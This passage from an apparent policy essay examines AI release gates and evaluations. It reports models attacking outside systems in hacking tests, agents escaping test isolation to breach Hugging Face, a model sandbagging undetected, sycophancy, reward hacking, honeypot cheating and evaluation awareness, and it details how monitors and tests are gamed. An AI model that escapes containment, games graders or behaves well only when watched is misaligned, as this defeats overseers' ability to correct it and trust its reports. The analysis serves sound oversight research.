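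OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's hacking abilities. In one test, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an attack, while Daybreak Blue, the version for approved security professionals, completed 92%. Most users therefore received a much less dangerous product than the one OpenAI had classified as Critical, which is probably the best argument for the release. The argument depends on OpenAI approving the right people and on attackers not taking over their accounts.

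The evidence about Astra acting badly on its own was more mixed. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the task and attacked outside targets, for example by trying to plant malicious code in open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 runs. Qu and colleagues found the same pattern in coding agents. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it is unclear how it would behave in a real system.

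OpenAI released a separate program to watch for such behaviour and stop it. The program runs alongside the agent, so some harm can occur before it reacts. It also cannot automatically pause some kinds of request from software developers.

Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. It wrote down less of its reasoning and had more control over what it wrote. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test and hide that it was doing so, it often went undetected. OpenAI said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. This limit could become a useful gate, but OpenAI did not say what the limit is or how it would measure it.

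### Alignment tests that can block internal use

Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass "blocking alignment evaluations" and go through a period of restricted use. Staff presumably don't get a model that fails. The timing of this gate is important because a misaligned model inside the company could do damage long before any public release.

OpenAI says almost nothing else about how this gate works. The system card does not specify the tests, the pass marks, the number of attempts allowed or who can override a failure. *Path to Astra* mentions that OpenAI strengthened its alignment "thresholds" after the Hugging Face break-in, so some thresholds probably exist.

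The choice of tests could decide the result. If the rule were that a model must never try to get around a restriction, Astra would pass a gate that used only the tests with the automated safety reviewer and the planted target, where it made no attempts. It would fail if the gate also included the test with other warnings, where it tried in 19% of runs. OpenAI notes that this test mostly covers low-stakes situations, so the company may have good reasons to leave it out or set a looser limit. But an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI made that choice before or after it saw the score.

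OpenAI built the tests with the safety reviewer and the other warnings after Astra had finished training. This kept them out of Astra's training, which makes the results more convincing, but it also means OpenAI could not have fixed those tests and their pass marks before it trained the model. A company can keep test questions out of training and still commit to a standard in advance if it registers the pass mark and the kind of test before training, and has someone else write the questions later.

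### Corrections after the release

OpenAI kept changing the system card after releasing Astra and listed the main changes in a log at the top. On 22 September, nineteen days after the release, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the original runs incorrectly. The card now shows only the corrected scores, so a reader can't see how large the error was.

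HealthBench played no part in the Critical decision. But a similar mistake in a blocking test could pass or block the wrong model, and that outcome would already have taken effect when someone found the mistake. The rule for a gate should therefore cover corrections, for example by requiring the company to apply the rule again to the corrected score and publish both results.

On the same day, OpenAI published results from updated versions of five alignment tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the safety reviewer 7.3% of the time in the new version, up from 5% in the old one, and its rate of attacks on the planted target rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. A gate with a 6% limit on the reviewer test would have passed Sol on the old version and blocked it on the new one. Astra scored zero on both tests in both versions, so the updates would not have changed its result. OpenAI kept the old scores in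 the main text and put the new ones in an appendix, which is better than what SpaceXAI did when it changed its honesty test.

OpenAI had also changed how it scored two of the hacking tests. It adopted a slightly different formula for ExploitBench, which raised scores a little. For SEC-bench Pro, it decided that the public grading program could not reliably identify which flaw an attack had used, so it added an AI agent to check.

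In one biology test, a model had to choose among five proteins without being told how many were correct. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out the number from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI discovered this when it analysed the models' transcripts, and it retired the test partly because of this flaw.

Results can also change when the same model is used in a new product. On 29 September, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that use Astra and keep working for long periods. OpenAI tested whether the agents respected the limits of each task when given a first task, several related ones, and then a final task. They overstepped in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. A gate that tested only short sessions would have missed much of this behaviour.

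### Rewriting the rules after using them

On 18 August, while it was still deciding whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. It wanted the new version to cover training as well as deployment, and to bring monitoring, alignment and security together. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building. Less than three months earlier, in a document about new laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) had still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

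There are good reasons for the revision. The 2025 version gives little guidance on how to train a Critical model safely, and this turned out to be the most urgent problem. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it did not. It had to decide what safeguards a Critical model needs while it was preparing to release one, when it had the most to lose from delay.

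OpenAI used the old definitions to classify Astra, so it did not move the threshold to make the release possible. It used them again for GPT-6 Sol on 22 September. As of early December, it does not appear to have published the new version. If another model reaches Critical before it does, OpenAI must halt that model's development until it has specified a Critical standard, though it could argue that it already specified one for Astra.

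## Two failures that no gate was checking for

A gate can stop a model only for a danger that someone decided to test for, and only at the stage where someone placed the gate. OpenAI had two incidents that no gate covered. In April 2025, the company updated ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never meant to release broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability.

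### A chatbot that agreed too much

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and received encouragement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a small change in its manner could affect many people.

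OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality, and the results "generally looked good". Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the model. Experts also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

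None of the release tests measured flattery, although OpenAI knew about the risk. Staff had discussed it for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged flattery. Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had turned that work into a release test. OpenAI did test for deception and invented facts, but it mostly used the results to track progress rather than to block launches, so a flattery test might have changed nothing.

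The trial with users could not make up for the missing check, because people often like a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, so the trial partly measured what the training had encouraged. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the model deserved it.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but released it because users had responded well. It later described this as "the wrong call". The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since the testers had not named flattery as the problem and some were more worried about tone and style. A company that withheld every update that felt slightly off would release very little. But OpenAI's account does not mention any rule set beforehand for what to do when the numbers were good and the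 testers had doubts.

### Blocking a launch without a number

OpenAI then promised that "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" of problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality could block a launch, even if user trials looked good. The company also said it would add tests for flattery to its release process, sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

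A program can't judge whether a model is too agreeable, but it can count votes. Suppose that ten testers each record "release" or "hold" before they see any results from the user trial. Each one wrongly objects to a good update 10% of the time and correctly objects to a bad one 40% of the time. If they judge independently, the number of objections needed to block a release has these effects:

| Objections needed | Good updates blocked | Bad updates blocked |
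|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 95% |
| 3 | 7% | 83% |
| 4 | 1% | 62% |

With a limit of three, the group catches most bad updates, even though each tester misses more than half of them. Testers with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things, so a real group would probably do worse. These figures are invented, but a company could estimate its own from past releases. OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or who decides whether their concern is serious enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the same doubts would stop an update now.

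### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. OpenAI had tried to isolate the models from the internet, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they reached the internet, shared discoveries with one another without permission, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to the test. The models ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

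The test's difficulty contributed to this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and with more time to reason, some tried increasingly risky approaches. OpenAI now wants to train its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task appears impossible.

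Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later, and the company connected the two events the next day.

A research prototype about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI (2026) said in updates to its first public statement that it had never intended to release the prototype, so a release gate would not have applied to it, however strict the gate was. The *Preparedness Framework*'s safeguards during development did not apply either, because OpenAI rated no model Critical until Astra in September. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European law may not cover an unreleased model either.

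### Why nobody was watching

OpenAI already had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. The company told Fortune that it had closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads". Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the monitoring was not running on this model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also writes that the company had underestimated its models' ability to hack real systems.

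OpenAI was running the test to find out how well the model could hack, but it had chosen its precautions by guessing the result. It may not have needed to guess. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argues that expert assessments and hacking tests had already suggested that leading models could carry out an attack like this one. Barry was writing after the event, when it is easier to see which evidence mattered. But a company doesn't need an accurate forecast if it prepares for the highest score the test could plausibly produce.

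Testing a model for dangerous abilities can also be riskier than using the finished product. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it while working on ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. Testing that brings out a model's full abilities therefore requires stronger isolation and closer monitoring than ordinary use does.

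OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors with hindsight from the investigation. People would also have had to act on the alert, and they had not acted on earlier signs. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They fixed the faults they could see and allowed the tests to resume.

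*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives even earlier that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time, and added no security measures. As with the GPT-4o testers, no rule required anyone to resolve the employees' concern.

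Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, found that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models in its own hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). One model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

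### Four gaps in coverage

The flattering update caused a kind of harm that no release test measured, and the break-in happened at a stage that no release gate covered. The same incidents also include examples of two other gaps.

| What a gate can miss | Example | What could narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted harms | GPT-4o's flattery | Testers who can block a release without a score |
| Stages before release | The Hugging Face break-in | A separate gate before risky training and tests |
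| Changes after release | More people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice | Monitoring real use and repeating the tests |
| Combinations of model, tools and users | Agents sharing discoveries across separate tasks | Testing the whole system, with many agents at once |

The risk from a model can grow after release even if the model stays the same. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does little damage when someone wants help with a spreadsheet, but it can be dangerous when they are deciding whether to stop taking medication. A gate that runs only when the developer changes the model would not detect this increase in risk.

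A combination of changes is hard to evaluate because each change can look safe on its own. OpenAI had tested several changes to GPT-4o separately, and each seemed to be an improvement. The company believes that together they weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery under control. OpenAI did test the combined model before releasing it, but it did not measure flattery, so the tests could not reveal the problem.

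With agents, the number running at once matters too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages before and during the break-in. Suppose that each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out of its test environment. If a company runs 2,000 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

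If the agents can't communicate, about two of them will get out on average. If they can, the first to get out can show the others how. The folder gate's calculations assumed independent runs, so they would badly underestimate this risk.

Agents can also change one another's behaviour. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm outside systems without permission, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part. A test of each agent alone could have given a good score to the one that went ahead.

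### Can each failure become a new test?

Defenders of gates can reply that a missing test should be added. When software developers fix a fault, they routinely write a test that would have caught it, and every later version must pass that test. After enough incidents, the gate covers most of what tends to go wrong. No other method could have listed every danger in advance either.

OpenAI has some evidence that this works. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another internal model, which could work on a problem for very long periods. Staff paused their use of it after it misbehaved in ways the existing tests had missed. In one case, the model had been told to post its results only on OpenAI's internal Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment and published them on a public website. OpenAI turned such failures into new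 tests, and found that improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use.

The company also added a monitor that follows a whole session, since a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. When it recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems generous for one of the misses, a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop and did no damage only because it timed out.

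New tests of this kind can prevent a developer from repeating a mistake if it runs them everywhere the mistake could happen. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its own models to the Hugging Face break-in, but it had restored access to the long-running model under the new monitor several weeks earlier. The company therefore already knew that a persistent model might escape from a test environment, and it had a monitor that might have helped, but it had not applied the lesson to the hacking tests.

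New tests are less useful against failures that don't resemble earlier ones. A company can use its incident log to estimate roughly how common these will be. If it has recorded *N* incidents, and *n*₁ of them are the only example of their kind, the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is approximately

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

This is called the Good–Turing estimate. With 40 incidents, 8 of which are one of a kind, it gives 20%. Even if the company wrote a perfect test for every kind of incident in the log, about a fifth of the incidents expected without those tests would still occur. The estimate assumes that the future will resemble the past, so it is probably too low for models that are quickly gaining new abilities. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do.

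After an incident, a company can add a gate that checks for more than a repeat of it. For example, before any test with reduced safeguards, a program could check that monitoring is on, that the isolation held up in a recent simulated attack, and that no report of a model reaching the internet remains unresolved. Under this rule, the warning from late May could have blocked the July tests even if nobody understood its importance, but only if the team had entered it in a log that the program could read.

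OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model "of Sol capability or higher" can use tools. This rule would probably have covered the prototype. But someone still has to estimate a new model's ability before testing it, and that estimate was wrong the first time. OpenAI could avoid relying on it by monitoring every model that can use tools, though this would take more computing power.

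Fixes can also fail. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had again reached the internet and accessed computers they should not have. This was the first such incident since the company introduced preventive measures. The article also mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked Australia's national health system, a breach that had become public the week before. The Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to notify it.

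Learning from an incident also comes too late to prevent it. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o within about a day, but it can't always undo what a model does. When the long-running model published its results against instructions, OpenAI quickly removed them from consideration by closing the submission. Other people had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cite them. That leak was harmless, but for a risk like a biological attack, a company needs to identify the right test before the first incident.

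## What happens when the measure is optimised

A gate turns its test into a target for everyone who wants the model released, so scores can rise without the model becoming any safer (Goodhart's law). When OpenAI improved its long-running model's results on a set of new tests, the model also behaved more safely in real use, but developers can't count on that happening.

Both developers and models can make a test score misleading. A developer may train a model on the test or pick the version that happens to score best. A model may learn during training to do whatever earns a good score, and then do the same whenever it recognises a test. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but does much less to stop a model that recognises it is being tested.

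### Four forms of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) also explain them in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents.

The regressional form arises because a score differs from the thing it stands for, partly because of luck. Suppose the company with the coding agent has twenty checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. Each one leaves the folder in 3% of tasks, which is too often for a gate with a 2% limit. In a test of 500 tasks, the luckiest checkpoint will have about eight violations, or 1.6%, and will pass. On new tasks, its violation rate will probably return to about 3%.

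If some checkpoints really are better than others, picking the best score does help, but by less than it seems to. When both the real differences and the luck roughly follow a bell curve,

$$\text{expected true rate} = \text{average} + \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{luck}}} \times (\text{measured rate} - \text{average})$$

where *V* is the variance. Suppose that the true rates vary around 3% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 500 tasks, luck has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, so the fraction is about 0.63. A checkpoint that scores 1% should therefore be expected to have a true rate of about 1.7%.

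In the extremal form, a link that holds for ordinary scores fails at extreme ones. Agents that rarely leave the folder are usually careful, but an agent that gives up on every task never leaves it. The folder gate requires at least 400 completed runs, which excludes such an agent only if "completed" means that the agent finished the task.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works out when heavy optimisation becomes harmful. It treats the measure *M* as the goal *G* plus an error:

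$$M = G + \xi$$

If errors in the score follow a bell curve, a higher score still tends to mean a better result. If very large errors are common enough compared with very good results, then among the highest scorers, results get worse as scores rise. For example, a company might compare 1,000 checkpoints, of which five are careful enough to earn a perfect record. Another ten also get perfect records, but only because a fault stops the log from recording what they write. Two thirds of the perfect records come from faulty checkpoints, even if the score is a fair guide to the other 985.

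The causal form arises when two things go together but changing one doesn't change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training against an imperfect automatic grader, gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but a model rewarded for length may just write more. Similarly, a company designing a gate might notice that careful agents usually describe their plans before acting, and make such descriptions a condition of release. If it then trains its agent to write them, the agent will describe its plans more often but may not become more careful.

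In the adversarial form, someone games the measure on purpose. A developer could game a regulator's measure, and a model could game a developer's. For instance, an agent might stay in its folder only when it recognises the folder test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this form because its models were too weak to game the measure on purpose, but it warned that later models might be able to.

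### Optimisation by developers and by models

A developer can optimise for a gate without meaning to cheat. Test questions can end up in the training data, as OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench. Staff who compare checkpoints on the gate's own tasks, or test again after every fix, are selecting partly for lucky scores. An auditor can look for all of this in the company's records, since a program can search the training data and count the checkpoints and attempts.

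Optimisation by the model itself is harder to detect. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at many tasks, and those scores set the rewards. The developer hopes the model will learn to do the tasks well, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. It could then use that skill on a test that neither it nor the developer has seen, and nothing in the company's records would look wrong.

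### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's training runs. Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

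This looks like the causal form. Writing about a shortcut usually goes together with taking one, but the penalty applied to the writing. A gate that counted shortcuts from the model's written reasoning would have recorded a large improvement. It would also have become less accurate, because a reader of that reasoning would now miss more than one shortcut in three, up from about one in nine.

Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That seems right, but Google made the mistake anyway, so a gate that relies on written reasoning should include a check that training did not reward or punish that reasoning. A program could do much of this by confirming that the graders never received the reasoning text, but it would miss indirect effects, such as a model learning to write its reasoning differently because its final answers are graded.

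### Siding with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model does what its grader wants even when its users or developers want something else. They used checkpoints from one o3 training run that included no safety training.

Simply telling a model what its grader likes would not work well, because models can be suspicious of claims in their instructions. The researchers therefore trained each checkpoint further on invented articles, papers and textbooks that presented the claim as a fact. They made two copies of every checkpoint. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewarded some feature *f* and that the developer preferred the opposite. For the other, they reversed the two. The measure is the difference in how often the copies show the feature:

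$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f)$$

A model that ignores both the grader and the developer has a gap of about zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points. Setting the grader against the developer also rules out the simpler explanation that the documents only made the feature more familiar.

The first experiments used harmless choices of programming style. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and an invented EU regulation, the gap stayed near zero. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

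They then tried a choice that matters more for safety. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could not finish the task without that tool. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
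|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A gate might block any model that breaks more than 10% of its promises. If the test makes it obvious that honesty is being graded, the late checkpoint passes and the earlier one fails. But the late checkpoint is much less honest than the earlier one when it believes it is being graded on results.

The researchers tested the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to game its tests. The gap was 33 points in the ordinary version and 86 in the trained one. It changed far less in a second model that Redwood had trained the same way, which matched Redwood's view that the training had affected that model less.

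These results don't show that released models behave like the late checkpoint. The checkpoints came from an older model that had no safety training, and the researchers had planted the beliefs. Safety training might reduce the gap, or it might just teach the model that graders reward honesty, and researchers could not use a test of honesty to tell which had happened.

### Models that recognise a test

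A model must recognise that it is being graded before it can deliberately tailor its behaviour to the grader. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which includes results from its tests of unreleased models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of the runs in one such test, whether it was being evaluated.

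Evaluation awareness isn't specific to Anthropic's models. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to capturing whether it acts. During a safety audit, an automated investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores how far awareness of the test shaped what the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (LessWrong, 2026), cheema notes that the judge linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether awareness made the model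 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's results.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line at the start saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

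Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost none of peralice's other honeypots. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flaws that nobody had planted. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 fell for the honeypots about three times as often as Fable 5.2, but peralice thought the two models lied and exploited weak grading about equally often. A gate made of honeypots would therefore have rated Fable 5.2 as much safer than Opus 5.5, which might have been mostly wrong. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

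A larger study from OpenAI suggests that evaluation awareness can also make models look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

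These findings are more consistent than they first appear. peralice's extra line announced a test and also said that the test measured behaviour. A model that knows it is being tested, but not what for, may assume that the testers want it to finish the task by any means. Højmark and colleagues' late checkpoint behaved this way when it thought the grader rewarded results.

AISI and Anthropic both concluded from AISI's cyber tests that Mythos 5 had been the most aggressive model tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

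### What a pass is worth

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model might distort a safety test that it recognises. The model might deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, or pretend to be well behaved on a test of how it tends to act. Either could help it get released or avoid further training.

Testers have some defence when they measure ability. A model can't solve a problem that is beyond it, so a high score is good evidence as long as the model did not cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in all of its capability tests, so testers have to check how the model got its answers. A low score is weaker evidence because the model may be hiding a skill, but testers can try to raise the score with better instructions, better tools or extra training on similar problems. To keep the skill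 hidden, the model has to keep failing under all of these. Apollo Research (2026) points out that the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for this kind of effort, and for safety margins to cover what it misses.

In a test of behaviour, extra effort helps much less. Behaving well for the length of a test takes no special ability, and a model that recognises one test can recognise the next. The testers want to know what a model does when it thinks the consequences are real, and they can't learn that from a test it has recognised.

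Some invented numbers show how this affects a gate. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that its model is safe. A safe model passes the gate 95% of the time. An unsafe model passes 10% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and 95% of the time if it recognises the test and adapts. The odds that a model is safe after a pass are

$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

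| Chance that an unsafe model recognises the test and adapts | Chance the model is safe after a pass | Chance the model is safe after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 18% |
| 50% | 88% | 30% |
| 90% | 81% | 60% |

In the bottom row, a pass barely changes the company's opinion, but a fail is still a serious warning. Running more tasks does not help if the model recognises every task as a test. The 299 clean tasks needed to exclude a violation rate of 1% would show only how the agent behaves in tests.

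Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should not excuse a failure on the grounds that the model believed it was in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they examined an AISI test in July in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. The model often gave invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. In simulated repeats, it frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

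A gate's decision rule can reflect this difference. A fail would block the release whatever the model wrote about simulations, while a pass would count only with evidence that the model behaves the same outside tests. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that such a rule would cause some false blocks, because models that misunderstand a test can do worse in it than in real use. The company could rerun the test with a clearer task if the rule allowed for this in advance and the company recorded both results.

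### How much the remedies help

A held-out test is one that the developer keeps out of training and out of everyday comparisons between checkpoints. It shows fairly directly whether the developer has trained on the public questions. If an agent leaves its folder in 1% of 500 public tasks but in 4% of 500 held-out tasks of the same kind, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But a held-out test becomes less reliable with use, because each time staff see a result and change something in response, they fit the model a little more closely to the test, even if they never see a question. The gate should therefore limit how often anyone may use the test.

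Refreshing the questions solves that problem but makes scores harder to compare over time. xAI's changes to its honesty test, MASK, showed how confusing this can be. A simple precaution is to run the old and new versions on the same older model, which shows how much of a change in score came from the questions.

An outsider should hold the secret questions, although keeping them secret can be hard. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there, and they end up in the developer's logs. The two sides must agree on who may read or keep those logs, or the tester needs a copy of the model to run elsewhere. Secrecy also does little about evaluation awareness, because a model may notice that a scenario looks artificial even if it has never seen it before.

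Using several measures helps if they fail for different reasons. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits in which the auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. A model that recognises the fixed tests may still reveal bad behaviour over months of use. But if the developer trains against every measure, they can all become unreliable at once. The developer should keep at least one out of training, and the model's written reasoning is a strong candidate. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends that developers keep this reasoning readable, since much of what is known about deliberate underperformance comes from it. It also warns that companies have used models to debug the software that tests those same models, so a misaligned model could sabotage its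 own test. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Reading the reasoning may therefore become less useful even if nobody trains against it.

More realistic tests address evaluation awareness most directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage research. They found no confirmed case, and also recorded how often each model remarked without prompting that it might be in a test. That rate should be reported with any pass, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Tests also have to keep becoming more realistic, because newer models notice smaller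 clues.

A developer could also measure how much awareness of being tested matters by running each task with and without a line like peralice's. The gate might then require a violation rate below 20% without the line and a difference of no more than five points between the two versions. A program can check both conditions. On peralice's honeypot, Fable 5.2 would fail both, with a violation rate of 34% without the line and a difference of 27 points. Fable 5.1 would meet the second, with a difference of four points, but fail the first because it cheated too often. However, a model that recognises the test without the line would show no difference, so a small difference is only weak evidence that a model behaves the same in real use.

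### Publishing the rule, protecting the questions

Outsiders can audit a gate most thoroughly if they can see its questions. They can judge whether the questions fit the safety claim, find faulty ones and run the test themselves. But developers can also train on public questions, and can do so by accident because the questions spread across the internet. A model trained on thousands of published safety tests may also become better at recognising new tests.

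Most of a gate can be public without causing this problem. The company can publish the safety claim, the threshold, the number of tasks and attempts, how it treats unclear results, and a few sample questions that it doesn't use in the test. An outsider can then check whether the decision followed from the score, but not whether the score was right.

A cryptographic fingerprint can make the secret part easier to trust. Before the test, whoever holds the questions adds a long random number to each one, computes a hash of the combination and publishes the hashes:

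$$h_i = H(\text{question}_i,\ \text{random number}_i)$$

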